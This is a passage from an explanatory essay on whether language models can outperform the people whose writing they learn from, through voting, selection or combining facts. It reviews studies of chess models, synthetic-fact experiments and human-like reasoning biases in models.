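Accuracy here means correlation with the diagnoses. Rₑ, the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, was 0.46. G, the correlation between that sum's predictions and those of the psychologist's equation, averaged 0.68. Rₛ, which measures how well the equation predicts the psychologist's own ratings, averaged 0.77. C, the correlation between the best sum's errors in predicting the diagnoses and the equation's errors in predicting the ratings, averaged 0.08.

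The equation's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. Inconsistency reduces the first part of the psychologists' accuracy to about 0.24, and insight that the equation can't represent adds back about 0.05. (The total differs slightly from 0.28 because these are averages over 29 people.) So the psychologists' extra insight added less accuracy than their inconsistency removed.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, while an equation fitted to those averages reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting an equation brought no further improvement. The best single psychologist was more accurate than either, at 0.39. A copy of the typical psychologist therefore beat people only in something like Cunningham's weak sense, which compares the copy with their average accuracy.

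Later reviews mostly agree with Goldberg. In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, including forecasting rain and predicting bankruptcies. The equations were more accurate in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, but 0.03 for experts, which isn't clearly different from zero. Gains also varied widely between tasks, and Kaufmann and Wittmann report the same for *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis of 249 task settings from 86 papers.

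Much of the gain in these results may come from adding up relevant information in the same way every time, rather than from freeing a better judge inside each psychologist from fatigue and distraction. Goldberg quotes two earlier researchers, Dudycha and Naylor, who thought that people tend to form correct strategies and then apply them inconsistently. This resembles the idealised-reasoner hypothesis, with inconsistency as the constraint. But *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that equations that give every score the same weight also beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes such as university grades, and those weights didn't come from anyone's hidden strategy.

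An equation also copies any mistake that the experts share. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn, which was then a way to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and an equation for a typical expert matched their predictions closely. But the equation's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield.

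### Five ways to beat many authors

A language model imitates millions of authors, which gives it more ways to beat them. Cunningham's full list has five:

- The model can give the typical answer every time, which removes the noise in people's answers.
- It can answer each question like the specialists who usually write about that subject.
- It can interpolate between people, combining what they know into an answer that none of them has.
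- It may start from better prior assumptions than people do, and so pick up a pattern in their records that they missed.
- It can exploit tacit knowledge, which people use in making judgements but can't put into words.

Goldberg's equations relied on the first of these. In 2023, Cunningham thought the evidence that language models beat people in any of these ways was unclear, partly because many tests treat human answers as the correct ones. Researchers have since tested the first three in experiments where they control or measure what the sources know.

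### A vote among the authors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when removing noise is enough. They define transcendence as a model scoring higher on a task than the best single expert who produced its training data:

R(model) > maxᵢ R(expert i)

R is the average score over the test questions. This is close to Cunningham's strong sense, but it allows any measure of success.

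If every expert is equally likely to have answered each question and the model fits the data perfectly, the probability it gives each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, asking the model a question is like picking an expert at random and copying the reply. The model's score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. Unlimited data and a network of unlimited size don't help, because they only make the copy more exact.

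This proof applies whatever the network contains. If a network had an idealised reasoner constrained to reproduce everyone's errors at the right frequencies, it would also get an average score at a temperature of 1, so an average score is no evidence against the hypothesis.

At low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Suppose the experts are right 40% of the time. The table gives the model's accuracy when the experts' errors are split evenly among six wrong answers (10% each) and when they all fall on one (60%).

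| Temperature | Six wrong answers | One wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The experts know the same amount in both cases, but their errors are distributed differently, so low temperature makes the model always right in one case and always wrong in the other.

A model trained on several experts can do well even if a model of any one of them would do badly. Suppose Ben names Canberra as Australia's capital 40% of the time and Sydney 60%, while Cleo names Canberra 40% of the time and Melbourne 60%. At low temperature, a model of Ben alone would always say Sydney. A model trained equally on both would give Canberra a probability of 40% and the other two cities 30% each, so at low temperature it would always say Canberra, even though Ben and Cleo are each usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues use a similar pair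 of experts to explain why the training data must be diverse.

But voting can't produce an answer that nobody gives. The average of several guesses at a tower's height may be a number that no one suggested, but when people vote on cities or chess moves, the winning answer is always one that somebody chose. On each question, a vote can therefore at best match the best person's answer.

### Chess players with low ratings

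Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with chess. They trained three networks, called ChessFormers, to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. Each network had 50 million parameters. The researchers didn't show the networks the board or give them the rules. The three networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

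At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of around 1500, although one passage in the paper puts the first nearer to 1450. The first network was rated about 450 to 500 points above the best players it had learned from. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage should score more than 90% of the available game points. The third network did not surpass the 1500-rated players in its data.

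To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate moves from 100 of the first network's games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The researchers conclude that low temperature helps a lot in a few positions, probably because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

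They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players' moves became less varied as the maximum rating rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They think a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Presumably a player rated 2000 understands things that one rated 1500 doesn't, and a vote among weaker players couldn't supply that understanding.

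This explanation is plausible but rests on only three sets of games. The measure of diversity also covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game. Alternatively, a rating of about 1500 may be the best that a network of this size can manage without seeing the board. That would also explain why the first two networks reached similar ratings from quite different players. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between these explanations.

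The Maia models also imitate human chess play, but each learned from players in a narrow rating band, such as 1100 to 1200, rather than from everyone below a cap. If players within a band share more of their mistakes, the theory predicts that a vote among them should help less, although purely random blunders would still cancel out. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They used three Maia models only as opponents, to measure the strength of each Stockfish level.

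In a separate test, the researchers found that low temperature also improved existing language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so the result doesn't show transcendence, but it suggests that the same effect occurs in ordinary language.

Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence only of removing errors, not of "novel abstract reasoning". But the networks had to do more than count their sources' votes for each move. Nearly every game is unique after about 15 moves, so they had to choose moves in positions that none of their sources had faced. That probably requires an internal representation of chess positions that is shared across players, which other researchers have looked for inside networks of this kind.

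### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

In chess, researchers can only estimate what each player knows. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* avoids this problem by using an invented world. The researchers kept the structure of a real database but replaced its names with fictional ones, producing about 54,500 facts that no existing model could have learned. They then trained models on paragraphs in which simulated experts stated their beliefs.

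In the first experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. For a typical fact, about 20 experts therefore agreed on the truth, while the other 80 disagreed among themselves. After training on the experts' paragraphs, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1, as the theory predicts.

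The task involves no reasoning, and the model only had to learn how often the experts gave each answer. The rise from 20% to over 80% therefore doesn't show that low temperature removed a constraint from a much better-informed component.

### Letting the specialists answer

Real people share many misconceptions, and a vote can't correct those. A model can still do well if the people who write about a subject tend to be those who understand it. Cunningham suggests that a language model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist.

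Suppose a hydrologist and an entomologist are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a question about water, the model copies the hydrologist with probability 0.9 and the entomologist with probability 0.1, so its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The same holds for questions about insects. On a test covering both fields equally, the model would score 82% and each author would score 50%.

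The model achieves this at a temperature of 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. At low temperature the model would be right every time, even if everyone who was wrong gave the same answer, because the correct answer already has 82% of the probability.

For two authors, a and b, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* proves that the model can beat both at a temperature of 1 only if

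E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an author's expected score on a question, g is the probability that text on that question comes from that author, and E is the average over the test questions. The condition means that the author who writes more about a question must tend to answer it better than the other author. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in both fields. If each author wrote half the text in each field, the product would be zero, and the model would be right 50% of the time, no more often than either author. If each wrote 90% of the text in the other's field, the product would be −0.64, and the model would be right only 18% of the time.

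Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the model beats both authors. If the hydrologist were also 90% right about bugs, the average product would still be positive, at 0.32. But the model would be right 86% of the time and the hydrologist 90%, because the model would sometimes copy the entomologist on water.

Cunningham expects selection to go wrong on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the least informed people may write the most. He notes that when GPT-4 was asked in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed the traits that the star sign supposedly gives people. The model answered as an astrologer would because most people who write about star signs are not astronomers.

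The second experiment in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* gave each simulated expert only 1% or 10% of the facts and varied how closely the experts kept to subjects they knew. The model's accuracy rose as they kept closer to those subjects, and it was nearly perfect with enough experts. The experts' false beliefs seem to have been random replacements again, so voting may account for some of this accuracy. A test in which all the non-experts believed the same falsehood would better isolate the effect of selection.

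A model that selects among its sources seems to know everything, as an idealised reasoner would. But each of its answers comes from someone who already had it, so it should fail on a problem that no specialist has solved.

### Answers that no author had

Interpolation could go further. Cunningham uses a small linear model to prove that a learner can combine two people's observations to answer a question that neither of them can. Suppose Ana knows from her café bills that a coffee, a roll and an egg cost £9 together and £7 without the egg. Ben knows that they cost £9 together and £6 without the roll. Neither knows the price of a coffee, but anyone who reads both their notes can work out that the egg costs £2, the roll £3 and the coffee £4.

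This calculation assumes that the prices add up, with no discount for buying all three. Cunningham's mathematical learner has that kind of assumption built in, while a language model would have to learn it from other text. His result also depends on people recording only what they have observed. If Ana and Ben also wrote down guesses about every other combination, he conjectures that the learner would average their beliefs and do worse than each person on the prices that person knew.

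In 2023 he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could. One of his closest cases was GPT-3's ability to answer questions in Catalan, which made up only 35 million words (about 0.02%) of its training text. He infers that it could answer some that no Catalan speaker could. If so, GPT-3 could use knowledge in Catalan that it had learned from text in other languages, which supports the idea of a shared store of facts. This doesn't show that it reasons better than people, since speakers of other languages may know the answers.

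The third experiment in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests whether a model can combine facts from different experts. Each simulated expert knew one cluster of related facts and wrote nothing false. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another which award that screenwriter received. Neither could work out the two-step fact of which award the film's screenwriter received. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the experts' individual facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could work out. They then tested it on about 65,000 two-step facts that no expert knew.

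The model got 34% of them right. Always naming the most common award would have scored about 20%, so the model was combining facts at least some of the time. Expressing the individual facts in more varied ways raised its accuracy to 37%. When the model wrote down the screenwriter's name before giving the award, its accuracy rose to over 60%. The researchers point out that writing out the first step turns the problem into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

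This is the only one of the three experiments in which the model gave correct answers that none of its sources had, so it comes closest to Cunningham's super-strong sense. But the model scored only 34%, even though it recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. With a component that could reliably combine two facts, it would have scored close to 100%. Preliminary runs suggested that larger models would do only slightly better.

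The result also bears on whether training finds short descriptions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* argues that a learner biased towards simplicity will combine facts once a table of all the two-step examples would be longer than a table of the individual facts plus the rule for combining them. Here there were about 54,500 individual facts and 80,000 two-step examples, so combining facts gave the shorter description unless the rule was very long. The network had to store the individual facts anyway, which strengthens the argument for combining them.

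Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples, which fits the argument. But the network never switched fully to the shorter description. Writing out the intermediate step helped a lot, so part of the difficulty may be that the network otherwise had to look up both facts before producing its next token. If simplicity doesn't reliably lead training to a rule for combining two facts, it is less likely to lead to a complete idealised reasoner, at least in networks of this size.

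### Patterns and judgements that people can't state

There is less direct evidence for the remaining two mechanisms. To explain how better prior assumptions could help, Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomers' observations, which contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give an astronomer's answer, based on a flawed theory. But if the prompt is the beginning of an observation made on that date, the model should complete it with the position that the cycle predicts.

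Such a model would behave much as the idealised-reasoner hypothesis predicts, because it would have access to the right answer and still give the wrong one when imitating a person. But it would have learned the right answer from records of where Venus really was, so we could conclude nothing from it about subjects where the training text contains only people's opinions. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of better prior assumptions.

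Tacit knowledge could help because a model that has learned how people judge arguments or summaries can be used to search for ones they would rate highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he notes the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted. But a base model predicts what an author will write, which doesn't require searching for highly rated text.

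### Which results would need a reasoner?

Voting and selection can reproduce several things that look like signs of an idealised reasoner. The table sets out how to tell the difference.

| Mechanism | How it resembles an idealised reasoner | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Accuracy rises far above that of every source at low temperature | Questions on which most sources make the same mistake |
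| Selection | The model is accurate in every field, even at a temperature of 1 | Questions that the usual authors on the subject get wrong |
| Combining facts | The model answers questions that none of its sources could | Questions that need a method of reasoning absent from the training text |

Combining facts comes closest to needing an idealised reasoner. To find the screenwriter's award, the network has to use one expert's fact to look up another's, so it can't keep each expert's knowledge entirely separate. That is some evidence for a shared component, which the hypothesis requires. But the component may only perform two lookups in a row, and the training text contained 80,000 examples of how to do that.

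The experiment also leaves out constraints, because its experts never wrote anything false. A closer test of the hypothesis would give every expert correct individual facts but the same faulty way of combining them. If a few corrected examples then made the model accurate on many kinds of combination, the best explanation might be that it had already learned the correct method but a constraint had kept that method out of its answers.

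## Do language models repeat human errors or correct them?

Most people get this logic problem wrong: if no artists are bakers, and all bakers are chemists, what follows about artists and chemists? People usually answer that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The correct conclusion, as long as some bakers exist, is that some chemists are not artists. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that people in one experiment gave this conclusion only 3% of the time.

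A model that copies typical people should make this mistake by default. A model that has learned an idealised reasoner, and represents the mistake as a constraint on it, should make the mistake only when something in the prompt suggests that the author would.

Neither prediction is certain. A network that has learned an idealised reasoner might still make human errors, because it might assume that an ordinary person wrote any prompt that gives no information about its author. A network that only copies people might still answer correctly, because logic problems mostly appear in textbooks and psychology papers, which are written by people who know the answers.

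Mistakes that most people make in the same way are the most informative, because a majority vote removes errors that differ from person to person. Krestnikov's models favoured correct solutions over random errors but not over consistent errors.

### Logic problems that people find hard

The problem about artists and bakers is a syllogism, an argument from two premises that share a term. Syllogisms come in 64 forms, 27 of which have a valid conclusion about the other two terms. For the other 37, the right answer is "nothing follows". Eisape and colleagues gave 30 versions of each form to base models in four sizes from Google's PaLM 2 family and told them to think step by step. They then compared the models' answers with those of 139 people. On the 27 forms with a valid conclusion, people were right about 50% of the time and the best model about 75%. The largest model did slightly worse than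 the second largest.

Part of this advantage may come from voting. For each problem, the researchers drew 30 answers from the model at a temperature of 0.5 and scored only the most frequent one, but scored each person individually. People's wrong answers to most syllogisms vary a lot, so a vote among the 139 people might also have been right more than half the time.

Voting should fail where people agree on a wrong answer, and the models failed there too. On the artists and bakers problem, their accuracy was very low at every size and fell as size increased. The three syllogisms that people most consistently got wrong also stood out for how consistently PaLM 2 got them wrong, and larger models were more like people in this respect.

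The results for one syllogism are harder to explain by voting: if some bakers are artists and no bakers are chemists, then some artists are not chemists. People did barely better than chance on this form, while two of the PaLM 2 models were substantially more accurate. A vote among people would produce the right answer only if their wrong answers were spread almost evenly. Eisape and colleagues suggest that computer code in the training data may have taught the models to reason better.

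The claim that these models are more logical than people also depends on leaving out the other 37 forms, for which the correct answer is "nothing follows". The models almost never gave that answer, so they scored close to 0% on those forms. A model that scored 75% on the 27 forms and 0% on the rest would score about 32% overall. People also tend to avoid answering "nothing follows", but much less than the models do. The models may give this answer so rarely partly because they are trained to predict text, and writers rarely state two premises in order to conclude nothing from them. The models did give this answer when the question was asked in a different way.

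People are also more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested people and five models for it on three tasks:

- completing comparisons such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…"
- judging whether syllogisms are valid
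- the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the participant must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other.

The right choice in the Wason task is D and 7, because a 7 with D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they pick 3 much more often than 7. They do better when the same logic appears in a familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. In an earlier study, fewer than half of the academic mathematicians tested got the abstract version right.

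On the comparisons, people and models were usually right whether or not the content was believable. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. On the Wason task, the models were generally more accurate than people, but content affected their accuracy more. People tended to make the mistake of choosing the cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule.

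Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the content effects. The models may have copied people's bad inferences, or they may have learned that believable statements are more likely to come next, because most text is believable. In the second case, the bias helps the model predict text, and there is no copied human error to remove.

These models came out in 2022 and 2023, but the effect has persisted since then. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which models preferred plausible conclusions whether or not they were valid, and a 2025 study that found content effects in several other rules of logic.

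### Which errors fade in more capable models?

One early comparison found more human-like errors in later GPT models. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, gave three GPT models 61 problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts people's usual answers, right or wrong. Human-like fallacies made up 18% of the results for GPT-3, 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4, so almost all of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If these are shares of all 61 problems, they amount to about 11, 20 and 21 answers.

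According to the theory, people's good and bad inferences come from the same patterns of thought, so a model could learn the bad ones from examples of the good ones. Cleo's method of guessing a tower's height likewise produced both her good guesses and her bad ones. If the theory is right, a network might be unable to separate the idealised reasoner from the constraint on it.

Early models also repeated factual errors. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions used for the Professor Smith result, most of the model's answers were untruthful until researchers changed the prompt.

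Later results depend on the kind of error. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave classic psychology questions to 12 models from 2023 and 2024. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how to forecast from past data, and six were about preferences. Larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten.

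On preferences, by contrast, later models answered more like people. Suppose someone gives you $1,000 and offers you either another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. Now suppose the gift is $2,000, but you must either lose $500 for certain or accept a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Yet both questions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, while the later Claude 3 Haiku did so on three and the larger Claude 3 Opus on four.

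Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. More accurate beliefs would fit the hypothesis that models learn an idealised reasoner, but they would also fit any account in which larger networks learn more. The change in preferences is less relevant, because whether the gambler or the person who takes the $500 is making a mistake depends on what they want, and as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, observing their choices can't tell us what that is.

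Reasoning ability may be uneven even on questions with right answers. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game that separates choosing evidence from drawing conclusions. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red and green equally often. In each round, the game may block up to three buttons. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the biased button.

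Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. That chance rises to about 52% if the button shows red on its first two presses, and falls to about 6% if it shows green on its first press. A good player has to calculate these probabilities and decide which button to press next.

People found the biased button about 61% of the time, roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the best of the models. The top quarter of the people did about 7 percentage points better. To separate skill at choosing buttons from skill at drawing conclusions, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the buttons they had pressed. The strongest reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but skilled people chose buttons much better than any model.

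This fits poorly with the idea of a single reasoner that outperforms people at everything. Text mostly reports evidence that someone has already gathered, so predicting it may give a model less practice in deciding what to check next. Part of the gap between the models and the human players may also come from the models trying to press blocked buttons, which the human players couldn't do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have caught up. Longer reasoning also made the models' beliefs change during a game in a more humanlike way, so a model can become more accurate and more humanlike at the same time.

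Newer models do very well on at least one set of questions that beginners get wrong. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, used 60 questions about what short Python programs do, each with a wrong answer that matches a common misconception. All six Anthropic and OpenAI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered every question correctly. This fits the idea that models make human errors only when something cues them, but the models could also be copying Python tutorials, which mostly give correct answers.

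### Imagined people who are too rational

Some language models underestimate how often people make errors. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose in 9,831 problems that people had answered. They compared the predictions with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of $100 has an expected value of $60, so the rule picks it over a certain $50, though a cautious person might take the $50.

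People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the real choices. When it answered immediately, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

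The result with monkeys shows that the model could predict irrational choices but predicted too few of them for people. One interpretation is that the model has learned to reason well but doesn't limit that reasoning enough when it predicts ordinary people. But people make a similar mistake about one another. In a second task, models and people inferred what someone wanted from what that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, and both fitted the assumption that the chooser was rational. If people write about others as more rational than they really are, a model could learn this error from their writing. Liu and colleagues also point out that editors remove mistakes from much of the text that models learn from.

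In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022, revised 2023) found a related problem with knowledge. They had models predict how imaginary people, identified only by a title and surname, would answer questions such as what the melting point of aluminium is. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of the imaginary people gave exactly the right figure, 660°C. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion, and earlier GPT models didn't seem to have it. In their other three experiments, which tested behaviour such as obedience to authority, the larger models reproduced the human results fairly well.

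A surname is weak evidence of what someone knows about metals, so the model may have given these accurate answers because it had no reason to limit the person's knowledge. But when Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old named Alice, it had her divide 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and work out that driving to the moon would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that the model was bad at limiting a character's abilities even when her age made the limits obvious.

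### Playing a beginner

By 2026 the best models could follow a constraint stated in the prompt. In another of Yeltekin's experiments, the prompt described a misconception and told the model to answer as someone who held it. For example, Python stops evaluating the condition "X and Y" if X is false, but some beginners think it always evaluates both parts. The table gives results for some of the 13 models. The remaining answers were wrong in other ways.

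| Model | Answer matched the misconception | Answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-coder (30 billion) | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-coder (7 billion) | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 38.3% | 55.0% |

Qwen3-coder's written reasoning started from the misconception, then switched partway through to solving the problem properly. Yeltekin thinks training on large amounts of correct code made it harder for coding models to imitate beginners. That explanation fits the two Qwen3 models, but of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the coding version followed the misconception more often.

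The prompt in this test stated the misconception, so to play a beginner well the model only had to work out what someone who believed it would answer. It didn't need to have memorised beginners' errors. Van Merwijk and Skalse's meta-reasoner works this way, and their psychologist could do the same. The results therefore support the idea that a capable network can reason about mistakes, but they don't favour an idealised reasoner with constraints over either of those alternatives.

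A simulated misconception can also be easy to dislodge. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play students who had given a wrong answer. Suppose a student says that 82 − 25 is 63 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A teacher might explain borrowing, give advice about some unrelated mistake, or say only that 63 is wrong. If the student is really confused about borrowing, the first response should help her most. Do and colleagues therefore score each model as

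score = F(relevant) − ½ × [F(irrelevant) + F(generic)]

where F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the correct answer after that kind of feedback.

On one set of arithmetic problems, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 switched to the correct answer 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after irrelevant feedback and 73% after generic feedback. This gave it a selectivity score of 0.10, where a perfectly selective student would score 1. A small Qwen3 model switched 94%, 93% and 92% of the time, respectively. Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any correction as a signal to abandon the student's belief and solve the problem themselves.

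The test is somewhat harsh because the prompt gave the wrong answer without the misconception behind it, so the model had less information than in Yeltekin's experiment. A real student who hears that 63 is wrong might also check her work and find the mistake, but she would probably do so much less often after advice about something else than after an explanation of borrowing. Fine-tuning on examples of selective students raised the score by up to 0.56, so the models could learn to keep a misconception for longer.

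Centaur is a more ambitious attempt to make a model behave like people. Binz and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning a Llama model on Psych-101, a collection of results from many psychology experiments. Their goal was a "computational model that can predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain". Centaur was trained to predict what people chose, whether or not they chose well, so it shows that further training does not always move a model away from human error.

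Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour but doubt that it explains thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test based only on outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks as people do from one that doesn't. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and says the same method could fit data that didn't come from people. Centaur's answers alone therefore can't show whether it uses a good reasoner with constraints or a large collection of human habits.

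### How post-training complicates the evidence

Most of the recent models in these studies had post-training, which often rewards correct and helpful answers. When such a model avoids a human error, post-training may have brought out an ability that the base model already had, taught it something new, or selected the persona of a careful assistant. Only the first explanation would support the idealised-reasoner hypothesis.

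Testing base models avoids this problem but creates another. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that a base model's output isn't necessarily an attempt at a correct answer. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain why it is wrong, so a base model might follow "Answer:" with a mistake and then explain it. A wrong answer might therefore be a good prediction of how the text continues.

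A right answer can be just as misleading as a wrong one about how a model reasons. Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism that other researchers found inside a language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to", it identifies the names, suppresses the one that has occurred twice and outputs "Mary". A similar rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, which is correct. But it would also complete "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are" with C, which does not follow. A network with this rule would seem logical on the first problem and biased on the second without doing any logic.

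Chan and colleagues go too far, though, in calling a base model's good reasoning "purely incidental" to its training. Textbook answers are usually correct, so a network that can work them out will have a lower loss on textbooks. But Chan and colleagues are right that a single prompt can't show whether a base model failed to find the right answer or correctly predicted that the text's author wouldn't give it. A better test would be to ask the same question in several contexts that imply different authors.

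Evidence on the effects of post-training is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy or content effects between base models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In Aher and colleagues' experiments, only later models gave the exact answers about aluminium, and the researchers suspected post-training was the cause. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found that human-like fallacies also became more common in later models. In both studies, however, the later models differed in other ways too, so neither isolates the effect of post-training.

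In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's biases come from its pretraining or its instruction data. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

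Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. But these clusters are weak, and every model in the comparison had some instruction training. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these two sets of instructions, but not that a base model has the biases before any instruction training.

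The base models hardly had the three biases that Itzhak and colleagues report for both stages. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable. Positive scores mean a bias in the same direction as people's, and negative scores mean the opposite.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
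|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brings out a latent bias left by pretraining. If they are right, fine-tuning does nearly the opposite of what the idealised-reasoner hypothesis predicts. Under that hypothesis, training on good answers should weaken the constraints that make a model show human biases, but the human bias became stronger in four of these six comparisons.

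The base models may score low simply because they barely follow the questions. A bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. A model that barely follows the question will answer both versions in much the same way, so it will score near zero whether or not it contains an excellent reasoner.

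## Does a model hold the right answer while giving a wrong one in character?

When a model imitating a careless traveller writes that Sydney is Australia's capital, it may have retrieved Canberra and then replaced it, or it may never have retrieved Canberra. The idealised-reasoner hypothesis predicts that it retrieved Canberra, and so does van Merwijk and Skalse's account of a psychologist who works out the right answer before predicting that the character will get it wrong. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the calculations that produce it.

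### Reading and changing a network's calculations

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next layer. A linear probe is a formula for estimating one fact from this list. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights that work best on examples where they already know the fact.

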